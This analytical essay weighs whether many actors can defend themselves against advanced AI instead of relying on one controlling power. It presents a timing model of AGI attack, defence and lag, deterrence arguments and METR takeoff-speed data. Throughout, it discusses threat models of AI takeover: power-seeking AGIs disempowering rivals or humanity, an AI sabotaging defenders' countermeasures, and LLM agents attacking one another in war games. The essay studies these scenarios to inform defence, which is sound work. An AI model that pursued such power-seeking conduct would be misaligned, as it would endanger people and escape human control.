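# Conditions under which distributed exits from AI risk become viable

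## What a distributed exit is and what it depends on

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers think such systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity, either because people use them as weapons or because the systems pursue goals nobody gave them. Most plans for preventing this put one actor in charge, such as a treaty body, a leading government, a careful company that builds such systems first, or an AI system. A distributed exit is a way of reaching lasting safety in which many actors can each defend themselves, rather than relying on a single state, company or AI system to protect everyone.

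A distributed exit depends on everyone else's defences improving alongside the strongest AI. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In its worse ending, the leading AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

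Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". On his view, helping one developer get far ahead removes the countermeasures that everyone will need if that developer's AI turns out to have the wrong goals. Many people, by contrast, oppose the free release of powerful AI because they think defence is hopeless, so a well-meaning developer has to reach superintelligence first. Buterin's argument has preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI, and that AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once or control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

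Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack, but he expected power to have consolidated too far by then for such a rival to exist. He thought even a six-month lead was probably too big, since the stronger system might find a strategy that the defenders missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better with several American companies within three months of the frontier, at least one of them with an AI that shares human aims. But he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

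In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would themselves produce the defensive technologies, and that in the scenario one coalition owns all the best systems and could build the defences badly. Buterin's picture therefore requires control of the best AI systems to be far less concentrated than in *AI 2027*. Tom Davidson, by contrast, thought a six-month lead tolerable, because an attacker would also need years to roll out physical infrastructure. Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the leader is and how long it needs to turn that lead into control.

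### What counts as an exit

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, sets the goal as existential security. In this state, the risk of existential catastrophe from AI (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is negligible and stays negligible at least until humanity has had time to plan its future carefully. The group asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, so surviving the first few years of very strong AI would not be enough.

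The bar is high because even a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a millennium. At a tenth of a per cent, the chance of lasting a century is 90 per cent, and the expected time to catastrophe is about a thousand years.

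Nuclear deterrence fails this test, in the group's judgement, because it works only while the nuclear powers behave like rational agents. The same problem applies to any armed standoff between AI powers. One reader of the essay suggested a world of a few such powers that avoid conflict, but another replied that rising machine intelligence would turn the détente into something else within a few years. That objection seems right as far as it goes. A standoff is distributed, but it becomes an exit only if its defences keep working as the attackers' tools improve.

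Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must be secure and must also keep humanity's options open, which rules out a stable dictatorship. The strategy must be plausible and must tell people what to do, and the whole should hold up under different assumptions about how AI develops. The group compares three candidates:

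- Under a moratorium, international institutions stop AI development beyond some threshold. This would be secure while it lasted, but it needs a level of global coordination without precedent.
- Under an "AI leviathan", one well-controlled AI system, or one agency equipped with AI, enforces safety on everybody. A mistake in its construction could be impossible to undo.
- Under defensive acceleration, the defensive uses of advanced AI stay ahead of the offensive ones indefinitely.

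Only defensive acceleration is a distributed exit. The group rates it as secure if it succeeds but hard to bring about. Profit-seeking companies will not put defence first unprompted, and nobody can always tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. If the plan also needs states to agree to hold back offensive AI, they will face the same temptation to defect that threatens a moratorium. The group suggests defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to another theory of victory than alone.

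Earlier thinking about how to end the dangerous period had little room for distributed exits. Dewey (2015) found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end it: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project empowered by AI, or some other decisive technological advantage. The omission is not surprising, because he was concerned with the risk from a very fast transition, in which many separate defenders would have had no time to act. The essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supplies the missing distinction between an outcome and the way it comes about. One institution imposing an "AI immune system" by itself would be a pivotal act, but many actors could in principle bring about the same outcome together.

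### The dominance doctrine

The dominance doctrine, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it, is the view most directly opposed to a distributed exit. Its adherents expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to win outright, and their argument has three steps.

AI systems first take over most or all AI research. Human experts then no longer limit the pace of progress, and whoever crosses this threshold with even a small lead pulls ahead at an increasing rate. Next, the leader puts its AI to work on military technology, such as cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. This gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which means it can overpower all rivals. Finally, it uses that advantage, by threat or by force, to shut down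 every other AI programme with little loss to itself.

A distributed exit requires a multipolar outcome, in which several powers coexist and none can overpower the rest, rather than a unipolar one, in which one AI power shapes the future. Many multipolar outcomes would still be unsafe.

The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner of the race will be able to keep its superintelligence under control, as Amadori and colleagues point out. This is an assumption about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developer or user intends. People who hold what the paper calls the extinction doctrine expect largely the same pace of progress but reject that assumption, so they expect the race to have no human winner. A third camp, which holds the replacement doctrine, expects AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the military or economic order. Someone who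 favours a distributed exit can agree with the first two camps that AI will be transformative and with the second that it may escape control, but must deny that a small lead has to become an insurmountable one.

Whether it does depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Buterin described three possible shapes in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage widens. If progress comes as a single step, whoever finds it first may take everything. As an example of faster-than-exponential growth, a leader six months ahead of a rival is 1.4 times as capable while capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable once it doubles every month.

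Some people want a single winner for the sake of safety rather than dominance. In November 2026 Scott Alexander defended a "Plan C" in an essay against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the proposal that alarmed employees of AI companies should resign and warn the public. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned with alignment widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the time gained to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) replies that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his further warning that several groups following such a plan would end up racing one another, each treating the others' speed as a threat.

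Alexander's position is milder than that summary implies. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. If bargaining fails, he sees no sense in pressing the better side to surrender alone. He has a point, and it applies to any distributed strategy. If the careful developers drop out and the careless ones keep going, somebody still has a long lead, but Buterin's argument requires the lead to shrink, whoever holds it.

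### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's programme, known as d/acc, is the best-developed version of a distributed exit. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead to the right direction. The d stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others.

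*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes building technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power. The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can cause harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it. The aim is safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The programme covers biological, physical, digital and informational defence, from cleaner indoor air to software with mathematical proofs of its security. Its defensive and decentralising goals depend on each other. Buterin argues that decentralised and liberal politics do best where defence is easy, and that hard defence tends to lead to a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

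He explains the combination by removing one element at a time. Without the defensive element, people spread powerful technology as widely as they can. That may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear, but where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. Spreading the technology also doesn't help if humans as a whole lose power to AI systems.

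Without decentralisation, a central authority picks the defences and enforces them, but that authority may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is Covid, where research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Without acceleration, society tries to stay safe by slowing technology down. Buterin objects that this gives up large benefits and is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but does not believe it can work forever.

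Buterin wants defence to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it is possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armour for everyone is not feasible. He believes that offence generally beats defence in AI, and would prefer international coordination over its development. The logic of d/acc does not show that he is wrong, since the answer depends on how much attacks and defences turn out to cost.

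The other objection, which Buterin calls the most compelling he received, is that if strong AI is three years away, nobody can finish the defences before it arrives. As stopgaps, he proposes legal liability for the harm that AI causes and, if that is too weak, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For instance, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies all sign a permission every week. He does not expect this to hold for long, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Even so, it would give a few bodies emergency control over computing power, although he otherwise distrusts central control.

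### The four conditions

Buterin's case also relies on diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers, states and the public. This happens mainly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He wants diffusion in order to keep a balance of power, but he does not think openness justifies advancing the frontier faster.

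Diffusion alone would spread danger as readily as protection. A distributed exit therefore depends on two conditions that keep power spread out and two that make spread-out power safe:

1. Takeoff must be slow and continuous; if it is fast or comes in a jump, the first developer across the threshold can gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone responds.
2. Capabilities must spread quickly; if they do not, even a slow takeoff can end with one power holding tools that nobody else can match.
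3. Alignment must be cheap enough for every developer; if it is not, the careful ones fall behind and the strongest AI systems may be ones that no human controls.
4. Defence must keep pace with offence; if attack stays cheaper, every new holder of a capability is another possible source of catastrophe, and frightened populations have reason to accept a single protector.

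## A timing model of whether several AI powers can coexist

Whether a small lead becomes insurmountable depends on how long the leader needs to attack and how long everyone else needs to protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem* (2023) puts these quantities into a simple model. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein wrote it as fellows of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It seems to have remained a draft. The centre's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page dates it to 23 May 2023, and the centre's profile of Kirk-Giannini lists it without a journal, beside another joint paper that did appear in one.

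### Four durations and one inequality

The model contains two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which the authors define as AIs that plan strategically and seek power. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard defends itself as soon as it can. "Takeoff" has a narrower meaning than usual here. It begins when an AGI comes into existence and ends when the AGI is freely pursuing its own goals and is able to attack or defend. Four durations describe the contest:

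- Takeoff time (TT) is the length of this process, which the model assumes is the same for both AGIs.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the laggard's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers another actor unless that actor has already completed a defence. An unfinished defence gives no protection.

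Suppose the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The laggard starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT.

Coexistence therefore requires AT > LT + DT, which means the lag must be shorter than the extra time an attack takes compared with a defence. If an attack takes ten months and a defence takes four, the laggard survives if its lag is less than six months. If defence takes longer than attack, even a rival that started on the same day would lose.

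The inequality also applies to states or companies that use AI, not only to AIs acting alone. In the dispute over whether a six-month lead is tolerable, it implies that the lead is tolerable only if an attack takes at least six months longer than a defence. Tom Davidson's point that attackers need years to roll out physical infrastructure does not settle the dispute, because defenders also need time to install sensors and air filters.

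### Turning guesses into probabilities

Nobody knows the three remaining durations, so the paper works with probabilities. The durations can fall in six different orders. In four of them the leader certainly wins, because the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. As an example, the authors imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence time about half the attack time:

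| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Depends on LT + DT |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Depends on LT + DT |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome, because the attack time can be the longest of the three and still be shorter than the other two combined. With a lag of six days and a defence time of five, a ten-day attack succeeds and a twelve-day attack fails.

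The paper's other method gives each duration a normal distribution. The leader wins when DT + LT − AT is above zero. If the durations are independent, this margin is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean DT plus the mean LT minus the mean AT, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. In the first example, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3. The average margin is therefore 57, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader is practically certain to win.

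In the second example, the lag averages 15 (standard deviation 3), the attack 30 (standard deviation 3) and the defence 3 (standard deviation 1):

- Mean margin: 3 + 15 − 30 = −12
- Standard deviation: √(1² + 3² + 3²) = √19 ≈ 4.36
- Probability that the margin is above zero: Pr(Z > 12/4.36) = Pr(Z > 2.75) ≈ 0.003, where Z is a standard normal variable

The result is this extreme partly because the assumed uncertainty is so small. If the lag's standard deviation were 9 instead of 3, the probability of a unipolar outcome would be about 10 per cent. If the average lag were 27 instead of 15, the probability would be 50 per cent. Real forecasts of the lag between two future AI projects would be far vaguer than either example assumes, so the method is better for comparing assumptions than for forecasting.

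### Why takeoff time cancels out but speed still matters

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. A takeoff of ten years delays the attack and the defence equally. A distributed exit could still need a slow takeoff, because the other durations can depend on how takeoff goes.

According to the paper, attacks and defences will both be quicker if the AGIs are already very advanced when they complete takeoff. The paper's example of limited resources shows how such a change in speed can alter the outcome. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader wins narrowly. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50 per cent longer, the times become 150 and 75, and the laggard survives with the same lag. If more capable AGIs instead halved the original times to 50 and 25, the leader would win easily, because the lag would not have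 shrunk in proportion.

Discontinuous progress can also lengthen the lag itself, since the second AGI may make its jump long after the first. If the laggard's takeoff lasts longer than the leader's, the difference adds to the lag. The paper gives the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to make a system aligned, as one reason takeoff times might differ.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the shape of takeoff matters too. He imagined a year-long takeoff that speeds up after nine months, at a "crossover point" beyond which the AI mostly drives its own improvement. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff makes no difference in their model, because only the timing of attack and defence counts. But that follows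 from their assumption that a defence either works completely or not at all. They concede that the shape matters if an attack's chance of success depends on the two sides' relative strength.

They suggest two formulas for that chance. One is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the laggard use in the conflict, and m determines how much an advantage counts. If m = 1 and capability stands in for computing power, a leader 1.4 times as strong as the laggard wins 59 per cent of the time, and one 64 times as strong wins 98 per cent. A six-month lead produces these ratios when capability doubles every year and every month, respectively.

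The other formula, 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))), uses the difference in strength instead of the ratio, with k setting how much that difference counts. If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's chance of winning stays constant under the first formula but approaches 100% under the second, because the difference keeps growing. Whether steady exponential growth is safe for the laggard therefore depends on which formula better describes a conflict between AIs, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

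*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument for optimism about gradual progress. Very advanced AI might overpower anyone with only today's systems but not a rival one step behind. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Both claims can be right because they concern different speeds of progress.

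### Why the authors expect one winner

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence will probably take longer than attack, and that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win.

The argument about defence comes from cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If a system has a hundred flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the defender fixes a different flaw from the one the attacker found. The balance may shift once defenders have the resources to find nearly all the flaws, so this argument is strongest when budgets are small.

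The argument about lag has less support. The paper says that more AGI projects would shorten the lag and that jumps in capability would lengthen it, but it doesn't estimate the lag, although observers can already measure the gaps between today's developers. Its case for a unipolar outcome is therefore weaker than the figure of 0.92 might suggest. That figure only illustrates what follows from assuming that the lag is much longer than the attack time.

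### Deterrence and partial failure

In the basic model, the leader attacks automatically. A more realistic version lets it weigh the odds. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed, V the value it places on winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. It attacks when

*p*V + (1 − *p*)F > N, or equivalently when *p* > (N − F) / (V − F).

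Suppose a leader values winning at 100 and not attacking at 50. If failure is worth 0, the leader attacks whenever it thinks success is more likely than not. If failure is worth −1,000, it needs to be more than 95 per cent confident. If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. The paper concludes that leaders will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as sanctions, lost trade or a long war.

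Buterin argues that such a penalty is achievable. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability of even partial failure could strongly deter it from attacking. Defences would only need to make a clean victory unlikely, even if they could not protect everyone. His argument is an important correction to the basic model, in which an attack cannot partly fail.

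Kokotajlo accepts that defences might prevent a single strike from ending the contest, but he does not accept that they would stop the attacker from winning the war that followed. In his example, even if France's power grid withstood superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones produced by the American and Chinese economies. If partial failure only delays victory, F is close to V and the prospect of partial failure does not deter an attacker. Buterin's argument works only if the survivors can still inflict heavy losses on the attacker.

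Nuclear weapons are the obvious way of imposing such costs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile: (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Here π is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war and I is the cost of the attempt. If D is 100 and I is negligible, the prize must be worth 900 when π is 0.1, but only about 11 when π is 0.9. The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this deterrent because the winner would be so dominant that its rival could not retaliate. Advocates of a distributed exit dispute the assumption that the winner would be that dominant.

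*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more sceptical of sudden dominance. A state with powerful AI would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions at once. Existing arsenals could therefore lengthen the attack time considerably.

They are also slow to repair if AI exposes a weakness. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of America's nuclear deterrent, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If an adversary's AI took only a year or two to find a way to track such submarines, a replacement that took eleven years to build would arrive far too late.

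### When the laggard can attack too

The model also covers the case where either side can attack or defend. The laggard can attack at LT + TT + AT at the earliest, and the leader's defence is ready at TT + DT. The laggard's attack therefore succeeds if LT + AT < DT and the leader has not attacked first. With an attack time of 20 days, a defence time of 60 and a lag of 30, the laggard can strike ten days before the leader's defence is ready, but the leader could have struck 30 days before the laggard.

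The authors think the laggard will rarely attack, since preparing an attack leaves it undefended. They also think the leader will usually prefer attacking to defending, because a failed attack leaves it roughly as well off as a successful defence would. The second claim is doubtful whenever a failed attack could bring nuclear retaliation.

The first claim is also doubtful if the laggard is a state. A state can attack before it has its own AGI, because it already has conventional weapons, cyberweapons and perhaps nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that governments may be tempted into preventive conflict if they fear that a leader with powerful AI would threaten their country's survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, but that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis, with huge amounts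 of AI-generated data to absorb and little time to decide. A laggard might therefore start a war even if it could not win.

Uncertainty about who is ahead should make both sides more cautious. Suppose an AGI knows that it is six months ahead of or behind its rival, and thinks the two equally likely. If an attack takes four months and a defence takes three, its attack would succeed only if it leads. It would also risk being destroyed while it had no defence in place. Concealing capabilities might therefore help preserve a multipolar outcome, although it also makes bargaining harder.

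Extra rivals should also favour defence, because a leader that wants a unipolar outcome has to defeat all of them. If it had an independent 92 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it would have a 66 per cent chance of defeating all five of five rivals, and a 43 per cent chance of defeating all ten of ten. The chances would not be independent if the rivals shared the same vulnerabilities, so the authors recommend diversity among AGIs. They add that more projects and more diverse systems might be worse for safety overall, since both make dangerous AGIs harder to prevent or control.

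Experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that having more players encourages restraint. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), AI agents played repeated games in which they could attack one another. In the baseline games, 27 of the 52 wars had two attackers and the rest had one. In games with more agents, 51 of the 65 wars had two or more attackers. Some of that increase is expected, because more players create more opportunities for simultaneous attacks. Still, the agents did not simply switch to defence, and simultaneous attacks became less common when they could communicate.

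### Bargaining

The model assumes that the two sides cannot avoid conflict by striking a deal. This is a strong assumption, because war destroys resources that both sides could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a strong state with an 80 per cent chance of defeating a weak one. Both should prefer to divide the disputed resources roughly in proportion to their military strength rather than fight.

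The political scientist James Fearon identified two main reasons why rational states fight. They may have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect AGIs. The commitment problem is especially serious if the stronger side is pulling further ahead. Whatever the weaker side concedes today, the stronger side will still have reason to attack later, and the concession will have made the stronger side more powerful.

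*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the same theory to conflict between humans and AGIs. It concludes that both kinds of failure are especially likely in such conflicts, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The prospects may be better between AGIs, since advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, as *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests. If so, several AI powers could coexist even when AT is shorter than LT + DT. Whether people would benefit depends on whether the agreement also protected them.

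### Repeated attacks and early defences

The model covers only one round of attack and defence. If the 0.3 per cent risk in the paper's favourable example applied independently in each of a hundred rounds, the chance of avoiding a unipolar outcome would fall to 74 per cent. Repetition can also encourage restraint if players expect to keep meeting. When the language models in the war games knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

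The authors do not think their model suits conflict between AGIs and humanity. Humans have no takeoff time or lag time, and disempowering them would look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Humans might still be defenceless even if no AGI could defeat another.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only defences that the laggard builds after its own takeoff. The paper suggests giving defenders a head start by having human engineers find and patch vulnerabilities beforehand, using automated tools. Buterin's programme would extend this approach to physical and biological defences. If a defence is in place when the leader completes its takeoff, the laggard's lag doesn't matter for the attacks it can stop.

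## Takeoff: how fast capabilities rise and how smoothly

A rival that starts behind, with no defences ready, can survive only if the leader doesn't get too far ahead in the meantime. How far ahead the leader gets depends on the speed of takeoff (again in the broad sense, not the timing model's narrower one) and on its continuity, meaning whether capability rises in small steps or jumps. Either very fast growth or a sudden jump would endanger a distributed exit. If capability grew smoothly but doubled every week, everybody could see the danger coming but nobody could do much about it. If capability barely rose for three years and then jumped when one company discovered a better way of training, defenders would have had plenty of time but little idea what to prepare for.

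### What a lag is worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses their capability as a time horizon. An AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, at which the AI is as likely to succeed as to fail. If time horizons double every T months and a rival trails the leader by L months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/T) times as long as the rival's:

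| Doubling time (T) | One-month lag | Four-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and the best closed models from January 2026. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, a leader four months ahead can do tasks about 50% longer than its rival can. If it doubles every month, the leader can do tasks 16 times as long, such as eight days' work when the rival can do half a day's.

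The formula assumes that both developers move at the same speed. If the leader progresses twice as fast as its rival, perhaps because its AI does more of the research, the lag grows by a month every month, measured in months of the rival's progress. After a year, a four-month lag becomes sixteen months.

The same calculation covers jumps in capability. If a discovery suddenly multiplies the leader's time horizon by J, this is equivalent to adding T × log₂ J months to the rival's lag until the rival makes the discovery too. With a doubling time T of 3.6 months, a tenfold jump adds about a year.

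Doubling an AI's time horizon does not make it twice as powerful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has even units, the way every extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how much this matters by re-analysing the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The best models are well above that point, so converting their time horizons into capability is more trustworthy than it would have been for the models of 2023.

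The capability gap produced by a given lag also differs between abilities. Most recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without this, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the doubling time since 2019 was about a year. At that rate, a four-month lag shortens the time horizon by a factor of only 1.26.

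### How fast time horizons are growing

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each AI, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

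METR (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time shortened to roughly 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, according to Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

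METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for the models it was testing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she had guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set contained few very long tasks and METR had only estimates of how long many of those took humans.

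Errors of this kind affect the lag conversion less than they affect the horizons, because the conversion uses the doubling time, which does not change if every horizon is too long by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The check did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

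A more serious worry is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Companies can train AI by trial and error on problems that a computer can mark, which include much of coding and mathematics but not tasks such as choosing a research direction. The November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

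In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, he calculated, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap might apply equally to leader and laggard, so by itself it is weak evidence about the value of a lag. More relevant here, he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If real research has a longer doubling time than METR's tasks do, a four-month lead is worth less than a factor of 2.2.

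Naam's figures probably understate progress, though. OpenAI's researchers have been giving their agents more complicated work as the agents improve, which slows the rise in the success rate. Four months at one company is also a short period for estimating a trend.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Today's doubling time may not last, because AI systems increasingly do the research that produces their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, are interested in whether the loop can speed itself up without extra computer chips.

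Their condition is that software efficiency must double more than once for every doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency means how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. Call the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort *r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort per month rises in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

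- If *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last. Starting from three months, five doublings take ten months in all, and the sixth takes less than one.
- If *r* = 1, every doubling takes three months, and progress stays exponential.
- If *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The sixth takes more than a year.

Small differences in *r* therefore determine whether a four-month lag stays tolerable. In the first case, a rival that is safe in January could be too far behind to catch up by December, even without slowing down.

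The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. If research effort grows only with the square root of AI labour, because the extra researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power, *r* must exceed 2 before progress accelerates. Uneven automation has a similar effect. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast but does not speed up the rest, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and it can never become more than twice as fast, however much the first half improves.

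The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

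Davidson takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Research labour had increased much more than he would have expected from the rise in capability, so the first stage of the loop looks strong. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed although its training compute grew no faster. That counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but it is consistent with a moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also appear only when developers train at larger scales, in which case a fixed stock of chips would limit progress more. He concludes that "it could still go either way".

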